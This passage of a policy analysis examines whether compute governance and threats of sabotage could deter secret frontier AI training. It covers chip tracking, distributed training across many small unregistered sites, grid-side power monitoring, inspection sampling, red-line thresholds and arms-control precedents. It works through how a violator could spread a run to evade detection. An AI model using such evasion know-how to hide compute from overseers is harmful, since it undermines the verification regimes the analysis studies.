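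Tracking chips from the factory, as Shavit proposed, would be much more reliable, and the industry is concentrated enough to make this feasible. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for those sold before tracking began. But tracking needs cooperation from the governments that host these companies, and a state with its own chip factories could keep their output off a foreign register.

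Baker and colleagues suggest two further checks. Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a site that isn't in any chip register. Inspectors could also compare a declared data center's plans with the building to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

### Spreading one run over many sites

A site with 1,000 chips is hard to find, but it would need eight years to complete 10^26 FLOP. For a long time, developers could not speed this up by splitting the training run across many such sites, because the chips in a large run needed extremely fast connections, so they had to be in one data center.

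Newer methods of distributed training loosen this requirement. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine what their copies have learned and continue training. Because the sites communicate less often, an ordinary internet connection is enough.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates how much training a violator could do by spreading it across unregistered sites. The simulation assumes that the violator has about two years and that no site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which a draft treaty from MIRI would require registration. In the simulation, passing 10^24 FLOP takes two such sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Passing 10^25 takes 34 sites and $31 million, and passing 10^26 takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

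The cost rises steeply because the method becomes less efficient at scale. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and a small site has too little memory for a large model. The simulated run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model only about as good as one that a single data center could train with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A violator could therefore exceed a compute limit this way and get only about a fifth of the effective compute that the limit was meant to prevent.

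These figures are extrapolated far beyond published experiments. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26. The experiments behind the simulator's main assumptions combined at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman applies the results to as many as 250 times that number. He considers it well established that distributed training can exceed the proposed thresholds, but not exactly how many sites the largest runs would need.

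*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It cites Mueller, who goes further and argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computers. Rahman's results don't support Mueller's claim. Distributed training wastes compute, so it needs more AI chips than a single data center would, which makes a register of those chips harder to evade.

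### What electricity records can exclude

Even the smallest site needs electricity. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) worked out what a government could learn from its own power companies' records, using the United States as the example.

The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100 chips. A server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kilowatts but in practice uses about 80 percent of that, so 16 chips draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds between 30 and 110 percent. Parshall assumes 60 percent, which brings the total to about 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses about as much as 20 homes. Newer chips could do the same work with 15 to 18 kilowatts, which would make the search harder but not fundamentally different.

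A load of this size almost rules out private homes. It would also stand out at most businesses if the site had its own meter. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and most of those use far more by day than by night. Engineers measure how steady a site's power use is with the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while chips training a model around the clock come close to 1.

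Parshall looked at 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts and found six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have to visit about 7,000 that contain no undeclared compute. The sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different, but a government could probably manage several thousand visits.

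Power companies already search for hidden loads of this kind. Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, in a search for indoor cannabis farms. In British Columbia, such farms were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that they numbered about 4,000 at the peak and drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent by using smart meters and comparing the power it sent out with the power it billed for. But that comparison would not catch an AI site that paid its bills, and a power company has no reason of its own to investigate a customer who pays.

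More detailed measurements could in principle reveal the rhythm of training, as in the experiments by Kimpson and colleagues. Parshall added the recorded power use of real training jobs to recordings from two campus grids. His detector's results ranged from finding the training in every hour to hardly ever finding it, depending on the job and where the measurement was taken. The signal usually weakened with distance from the site. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, so one false alarm per line per day would add up to about six million a month.

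The records can't rule out a small site that shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes that somebody would notice the site if it used more than a fifth as much power as the business. On that assumption, about 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity to hide 16 chips, and inspectors would have to visit them to be sure that none does.

### How many visits remain

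Inspectors don't need to visit all 235,000. In Parshall's version of the simulator, a two-year run of 10^26 FLOP takes 131 sites with 16 chips each, and finding any one of them would reveal that something was going on. The rule for sampling plutonium cans gives the number of random visits needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one find:

235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300 visits in two years, or **about 2,650 a year**.

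This assumes that inspectors who visit the right address always find the chips. If they missed them half the time, they would need twice as many visits. For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 workplace inspections a year.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Sites with 16 chips | Visits a year | If half the visits fail | If the size of the sites is unknown |
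|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

Searching for a run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than a tenth as many visits as workplace safety inspections do, and searching for a run of 10^27 FLOP would take less than a hundredth. A run of 10^25 FLOP is much harder to catch because it needs so few sites. Searching for one would take 80 percent as many visits, or considerably more if some visits failed or inspectors didn't know what size of site to look for.

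The counts also depend on power records flagging every site that adds more than a fifth to its host's load. Parshall tested a crude method that looked only for a lasting rise in monthly electricity use, and it missed 17 to 26 percent of the sites it should have caught. Those misses would roughly double the number of visits. If half the visits also failed, inspectors would need about four times as many as in the third column, or about 10,600 a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Better methods would presumably miss fewer sites, but nobody has measured their error rates.

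Rahman estimates 4,706 sites for the same run, far more than Parshall's 131. Parshall assumes internet connections ten times as fast and changed how the simulator penalizes combining many copies. Rahman's figures give more reason for optimism about inspection, since a run spread across 4,706 sites among 235,000 would take only about 75 visits a year to expose. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman's 34 sites would take about 9,900 visits a year, compared with 24,100 for Parshall's 13.

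Parshall allowed two years for a discovery because a treaty that slowed AI progress would make runs that long worthwhile, whereas at the present pace a run longer than about 4.5 months is soon out of date. A violator who wanted to finish in 4.5 months would need more than five times as many sites. Inspectors would then have more sites to find but less time to find them, so they would still need to make about 2,650 visits a year.

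For a threat of sabotage to work, the discovery must also come early enough to act on. At 2,650 visits a year, the chance of finding a site used in the two-year run is 53 percent in the first six months and 78 percent in the first year. If the response took several months to prepare, the chance of detecting the run in time would be well below the 95 percent that Parshall aims for.

### What a violator gains by splitting a run

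A violator could complete the same 10^26 FLOP in two years at one fairly large site or many small ones. Parshall's inspection counts imply the number of possible hosts given below.

| Chips per site | Sites needed | Possible hosts | Visits a year for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | About 700 | 330 |
| 128 | 18 | About 21,000 | 1,630 |
| 16 | 131 | About 235,000 | 2,650 |

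Smaller sites can be hidden in many more places, but the violator needs more sites, and each one gives the inspector another chance to detect the violation. Splitting the compute from one site into 131 multiplies the number of possible hosts by about 340, but it multiplies the inspector's work by only eight.

Besides random visits, the violator risks being reported by people who work at the sites or supply them. Parshall estimates that 131 sites would keep at least one or two technicians busy full time, and electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own staff might also notice the equipment. Rahman expects a distributed run to need a much larger workforce than a single data center. If each site had a 1 percent chance per year of being reported (an invented figure), a single site would almost certainly go unreported that year, but the chance of at least one report from 131 sites would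 be 73 percent.

Finding one site can expose the whole run, because its equipment and records may lead inspectors to the others. Rahman gives this as a reason to expect much from short-notice inspections. He also warns that inspectors who find one site may not be able to prove that it belongs to a larger run. A university or small company could plausibly buy sixteen chips, so finding them might prove little by itself.

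Discovering a hidden run is less useful to a state that wants to sabotage it than to a government that wants to prosecute its owner. With 5,300 random visits, inspectors would find an average of three of the 131 sites. Destroying those three would remove about 2 percent of the chips, and some distributed methods keep working when sites drop out. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to act against all the suspected sites at once. An attacker would have to do the same, after tracing most of the network without alerting its owner. Many of the targets would be ordinary workplaces, which would raise the cost of sabotage (K in the earlier model) and the harm from a mistake (W). The chance that sabotage works against a distributed run could be low even when the chance of detection is high.

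### Searching a rival's territory

Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own country for a private violator. Such a government can trust the power records, and its inspectors can lawfully enter a business. His calculations leave out sites that generate their own electricity.

A state that wants to deter a rival may have none of these advantages. If the rival's government is behind the secret project, it can falsify or withhold the power records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring electricity use requires the power companies' cooperation and that aerial photography requires access to the rival's airspace. Satellites require neither. Sensors that detect vibrations or noise can help confirm that an underground site exists, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

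By hacking its rival's electricity records, a state might get a list of suspicious addresses, but it would have no right to visit them. Suppose its agents could secretly check 50 places a year, and the rival had as many possible hosts as the United States. Random checks would have about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one of 131 sites in two years. The agents would have to check about 1,750 places to reach the 62.5 percent chance needed to deter the rival in the original sabotage example. Espionage can do better only by following leads, such as a chip purchase or an employee who talks, and no sampling formula can estimate how often those turn up.

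Rahman rated the countermeasures separately for private violators and for states. He expects a chip register with location checks to be highly effective against private violators and moderately effective against states. He rates whistleblower programs high against private violators but low against states, because a foreign program can't easily reach or protect people who work for their own government. He rates short-notice inspections as moderately effective against both. Rahman thinks combining these measures could reveal even a state's secret training run, but this is a judgment, and he gives no detection rates for states that could be used in an inspection game. Two of the measures also require an agreement or the cooperation of chip makers.

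Without an agreement, the threatening state has satellites, sales records and spies. These could probably reveal a new data center of 100 megawatts or more during construction. They would be much less reliable against a concealed 10-megawatt site, and very weak against a network of small sites. To police a threshold by itself, the threatening state would have to set it high enough that a rival could cross it only with a large and conspicuous site.

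A rival that has promised nothing also has little reason to hide its largest data centers. Companies announce theirs in press releases, and Epoch AI publishes satellite pictures of them. A state can find these sites easily, but the pictures do not show whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to run AI systems that design more advanced ones.

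## Whether compute reveals the thing to be deterred

Even if inspectors could find every AI chip in a rival's country and see how heavily each one was being used, they might not be able to tell whether the rival had crossed the sabotage threshold. Satellites and meters measure computing, but the state threatening sabotage fears what an AI model can do, or how quickly AI systems could build a better one.

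### Three possible thresholds

Most proposals put the threshold at an amount of training compute, a level of capability, or the point at which AI automates AI research.

| Threshold | Evidence of a crossing | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An amount of training compute | Chips, electricity use, records of training runs | The data center's owner and, in part, chip makers, power companies and anyone with satellites |
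| A level of capability, such as skill at cyberattacks | Test results and the model itself | The developer, until it releases the model |
| AI that automates AI research | Records of what AI agents did, how often people had to step in, and how fast new models improve | The developer |

A capability threshold is closer to what a state fears than a compute threshold is, but a foreign government can check it only through spies or after a release. Wildeford and his coauthor Oscar Delaney add that a rival might struggle to judge how dangerous the AI was even if the project went ahead in the open. MIRI's essay points out that developers have the same trouble. They can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and a model can become more capable after its main training if they give it tools or train it further. Capabilities also tend to improve together. A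 company that only wanted a model better at programming would probably get one better at AI research too, and could approach the threshold without meaning to.

Automated research need not involve a large training run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a handful can run a copy of it. A model that was good enough at research could find better algorithms while its owner stayed within every limit on training. Running thousands of copies as researchers would take many more chips, but a power meter would probably not distinguish those chips from ones serving customers, since both would be running a finished model.

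### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

To see the effect on a threshold, suppose a dangerous capability now requires 10^26 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could produce it in 9.5 months. The table shows how many chips could produce it in the same time in later years, and includes a middle rate added for illustration.

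| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after one year | After two years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,300 | 1,100 | 25 months |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 100 | 12 months |
| 60 times | 170 | 3 | 7 months |

A site with 1,000 chips is much harder to find than one with 10,000, so a state that could police this capability today would lose that ability in about two years at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and in seven months at the fastest. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips also get cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so even at the slowest rate, the cost of reaching the capability would fall almost fourfold every year.

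The estimates differ so much partly because the quantity is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, and for gains in capability at a fixed amount of compute. The second method gave gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. According to the paper, careless use of such comparisons could yield an estimate of 5^12 times improvement a year, or fivefold every month.

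*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to a new model design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger, so much of what looks like steady yearly progress may come from the growth of compute budgets, which rose about fourfold a year. This would help a compute threshold work, because a violator confined to a small hidden site would benefit less from the new methods than a large developer does. However, the result rests partly on extrapolation, and it covers a period before AI did much of the research.

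A treaty could lower the threshold every year, though inspectors would then have to search for ever smaller sites. Barnett's plan would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the field, so a secret program that recruited several of them might attract attention. Interviews would be of little use once AI systems were doing the research.

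### Arnold's four problems

In his August 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could observe each other's projects well enough for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state can't respond to a crossing it can't see.

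Arnold's most basic complaint is that chips, compute and data centers are poor proxies for progress. He wants states to also watch a "second big three" of new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Arnold quotes *The Cipher Brief*, which reported that senior officials under both Biden and Trump professed surprise, and took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

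The surprise is fairly weak evidence about spying, because officials may not know or say everything their agencies know, and DeepSeek published its model rather than hiding it. It is better evidence about proxies, since an observer who ranked developers by their chips would probably have ranked DeepSeek too low. Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this directly. They come closest when they remark that security at most laboratories is lax, which would let a spy report a new algorithm that no satellite could photograph. The threat would then depend on spies, and counting chips would add little to it.

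Arnold's second worry is that progress may come in spurts. A state that feared a sudden breakthrough might attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, might strike first, so each side's fear would increase the other's. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion would take months to years, that would largely answer this objection, but only if the observer noticed the start. A rival that discovered a nine-month recursion in its eighth month would have little time left to respond.

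Arnold also expects development to be widely dispersed. When he wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models, some at several sites, and there were more in Europe. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. This is a good reply where data centers are concerned, but it is less convincing about research, because a laboratory can work out a better algorithm in one place and train the model in another, and a spy agency would have to cover every site.

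The last of the four problems is that espionage can provoke a rival. Botched spying missions nearly led to escalation during the Cold War, and a state that expected to be spied on would tighten its secrecy. It might also spread false information to seem less advanced than it was. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology, even when the stakes are low. MAIM would therefore be unlikely to add much provocation. They don't address deliberate deception, which would lower the probability of detection by an amount the inspector could not know.

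### A line that a rival can cross by degrees

MIRI's essay sets conditions that any red line must meet. A rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The essay argues that an intelligence recursion is a poor red line because it comes about as late as a state could react. The permitted activity is also very close to the forbidden one, since a company is allowed to let AI systems write software by themselves, and much of AI research consists of writing software. Wildeford and Delaney likewise find only gradual advances in AI development, and nothing that corresponds to a missile launch.

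Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a specific enough line, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. Laws often use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people, and states could clarify a vague line through continuing talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from an early, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far. They concede that a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) would be too vague to guide anyone.

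This partly answers the objection that the line is unclear, but not the objection that nobody can monitor it. The comparison with law seems to favor the critics, because a court hears evidence from both sides before deciding what was reasonable, and the loser can often appeal, while a state watching a foreign laboratory has only fragments of evidence and no judge. Sabotage used as a message also risks punishing a rival that had kept within the line as it understood it. In the earlier model, that risk raises the share of violations that the inspector has to stop.

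MIRI prefers an earlier threshold, on chips or data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier thresholds may be necessary if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, and they expect inspections to make those thresholds enforceable. So the two sides disagree more about whether states can reach a workable threshold by starting with a late one than about where that threshold lies.

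A state could use a compute threshold in two ways, which have very different error rates. One is to treat a large training run as a sign of a dangerous project. Suppose the state's monitoring detects 90 percent of large runs, but only two thirds of dangerous projects involve one. (Both figures are invented.) It would then detect 60 percent of dangerous projects, slightly less than the 62.5 percent needed to deter the rival in the original sabotage example. Many harmless projects would also set off the alarm. If ten developers passed the threshold in a year and one of them had a dangerous project, nine out of ten alarms would be false.

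Alternatively, the state could make the large run itself the violation. The alarm would then be right whenever the measurement was right, and nobody would have to guess at the developer's intentions. But the rival would have to give up every harmless use of large training runs, so it would be more tempted to break the rule. The rule would also allow some dangerous projects, including any that automated research with a model trained below the limit.

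### What the companies measured in 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred threshold is no longer wholly hypothetical, because AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

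OpenAI published a second report in November, *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the increase may reflect better choices about what to delegate. In interviews, researchers attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

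By these measures OpenAI had not reached "fully autonomous" research, though it was moving steadily toward it. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. They could not have learned from counting its chips whether agents finished 23 percent of their tasks or 46 percent.

The September report also shows how little total computing can reveal about a change in the work. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 percent for other models. The rise offset about 85 percent of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A power meter could easily have missed this change. The total might also have barely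 changed if the company had moved chips from permitted work to forbidden work.

Anthropic gave outsiders a closer look by hosting staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and the use of AI. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

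Anthropic has its own threshold that can be used to test this estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company considers progress "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. In a public document in August, the company had said that the speedup was not yet twofold, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version, the company called a larger speedup plausible.

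So the company and an outside specialist could not agree on whether it had crossed a numerical threshold, even after eleven weeks of invited inspection. Suppose that a rival state had made a doubling its threshold for sabotage. If we treat METR's estimate as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above two. The inspector in the earlier example had to be 57 percent sure before attacking, so it would have held back. A foreign state would have had much less evidence than METR did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

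Cotra's analysis suggests that even accurate test scores would understate how much more productive a laboratory's researchers had become. A model's capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing is held fixed, researchers have to become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find, so a rival that saw progress double might be seeing the result of a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity.

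Faster algorithmic progress would also make a compute threshold obsolete sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability had been falling threefold a year, progress two to three times as fast would make it fall 9-fold to 27-fold a year. The time until 1,000 chips could do the work of 10,000 would shrink from 25 months to between 8 and 13.

This evidence gives some support to both sides of the argument over red lines. The acceleration has built up over a year or so, which fits Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast of months to years better than it fits an overnight breakthrough. But there has been no obvious moment at which a rival could say the line had been crossed, as MIRI's essay predicted.

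### Disclosure laws and outside auditors

OpenAI argues that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. Existing rules require less. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes two state laws for large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline. A framework explains what a company would do about a danger, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. Neither regularly measures how much research AI is doing.

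Auditors could supply one. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). METR's work gives some idea of what auditors can add. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk from automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, in part because a staff survey was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

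The public could check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff had found most informative. A government that could demand the full version would know more than a foreign government reading the published text.

Disclosure laws help a government keep an agreement, because it can hardly promise a rival that none of its companies will automate research if it doesn't know what they are doing. The laws are much less useful for deterrence. Under American disclosure laws, Washington learns about American companies, and Beijing learns whatever those companies publish, but Washington gets no comparable view of a secret Chinese project. If China had a matching law, the Chinese government would receive the reports and decide what to pass on.

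A threat of sabotage would also change what companies were willing to publish. OpenAI could report its 46 percent without expecting anyone to attack its data centers. If a rival threatened to strike once the figure reached 60 percent, the company would have good reason to stop publishing it or to define the tasks so that it stayed below 60. An auditor could prevent this only if the rival trusted it, and the rival might not trust an auditor paid by the company under an accord with the company's own government.

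The hardest case is a project that a government runs itself. Barnett warns that states may refuse inspectors access to classified research programs, just as they refuse access to military data centers. Barnett adds that refusal is a problem even if no such program exists, because the other side needs proof that there is none.

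## What inspection gives away to a rival

In the one-period inspection game, a party that complies gets the same payoff whether or not inspectors come, but governments are seldom indifferent to inspection. An inspector who confirms that a data center is not training a forbidden model may also learn what else the chips do, how the owner protects them and where the power lines enter. Fear of revealing this can prevent an agreement both sides would otherwise want.

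### Transparent enough and still safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem with two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches. In each period, the watching state either takes a costly action, such as an attack or a military buildup, or offers terms for dividing what they are disputing. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Both states notice a success. If an investment has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability d. The model has no false alarms.

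A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and the watching state can use this saving, S, to reward compliance. Cheating doesn't pay if

**δ(λ + d(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(N − V) − k**

where N is what the arming state expects once it is armed, V is what it expects if the deal collapses, and δ is the value of a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now. The left side is the reward that a cheater would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating comes to light. The right side is what it would gain.

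For illustration, suppose the disputed issue is worth 10 in total and a conflict would leave each side with 4, so a deal saves 2. A newly armed state expects 9. Investing costs 0.1 and succeeds 30 percent of the time, and δ is 0.9. Then d must be at least 56 percent. If satellites and spies can achieve that, the states can make a deal without inspections.

If they can't, the arming state has to let monitors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitors learned only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could raise d as far as necessary. In Gan's model, monitoring can become too expensive for an agreement to survive, but Coe and Vaynman ignore the budgetary cost of monitoring because inspectors are cheap compared with weapons or wars.

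Deals fail in the model because monitoring can also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. If that state learns too much, it does better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses to be monitored. In the example, the watching state's payoff from a conflict starts at 4, and no deal satisfies both sides once it rises above about 4.6. Suppose that satellites and spies alone detect 30 percent of investments, and that each further 10 percentage points of detection shifts some of the conflict payoff from the other state to the watching state.

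| Payoff moved per 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection that is safe to allow | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 64% | 91% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 76% | 61% | No |

A watching state with better prospects in a conflict concedes less in a deal. This makes arming more tempting for the watched state, so more detection is needed to deter it. In the last row, no level of monitoring both deters cheating and is safe to allow.

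Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst where the forbidden activity is small, resembles permitted work or takes place beside other secrets. Inspectors could police a ban on making bomb material by visiting a few large plants, but to police a ban on turning the material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases. Similarly, in AI, a limit on the size of data centers requires little access, while a limit on automated research requires inspectors to see what a laboratory's AI agents are working on.

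### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and spies could count the hulls. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made commercial aircraft could soon switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how weak it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Large data centers are somewhat like the battleships, while AI research is more like the aircraft factories.

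United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s risked exposing secrets that concerned Saddam Hussein's survival. The United States was trying to get him overthrown at the time. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also ran his personal security. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq mostly obstructed inspectors at sites tied to Saddam's security, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide.

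Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That may be too strong, since American officials often treated the inspectors' failure to find weapons as a sign of deception. But the case shows that refusing inspections can be weak evidence of guilt. Shavit's rule for AI data centers, which treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, could lead to the same mistake.

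Cold War talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. The INF Treaty still needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. Washington gave up on inspections anywhere at any time and instead proposed access to a single missile factory. Soviet leaders came to believe that inspections would embarrass their military more than endanger it.

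According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean the trade-off caused that much spending. An older explanation blames domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home demand intrusive monitoring, which the other side refuses because of what it would reveal. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, it argues that political upheaval inside a country can make arms control possible.

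### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording.

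Each additional inspection would have reduced the uncertainty about secret tests but also given inspectors another chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation.

A calculation could not have settled the matter without assumptions about the cheater. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten of 100 suspicious tremors a year were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53 percent chance. A government that stood to lose as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating would be deterred only if the chance of being caught were at least 50 percent, so seven inspections would deter it and three would not. But if the cheater needed only one test, the chances would be 3 and 7 percent,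 and neither quota would deter it.

Daley takes another example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favorable to the cheater, while supporters emphasized the difficulties. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a hidden training run an AI treaty must be able to detect, with some objections exposing real flaws and others meant to kill the agreement.

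The treaty signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, the only kind for which a ban would have required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could leave a similar gap if it limited the large data centers that satellites can see but not smaller sites or research.

### What monitoring data says about an AI program

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To check the size of a run, a monitor might ask for chip counts, connections between chips, network traffic and hours of use. The monitor could also learn from this information how fast the other country can mobilize its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

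Even reports that give only total chip use could, over time, show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases. The monitored state also has to consider what its rival might learn from the stored data in a few years, with better AI.

Daley therefore argues that better analysis can make agreement harder. A government that fears such inferences hands over less data. The other side becomes less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government even more fearful. Domestic opponents can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter monitoring.

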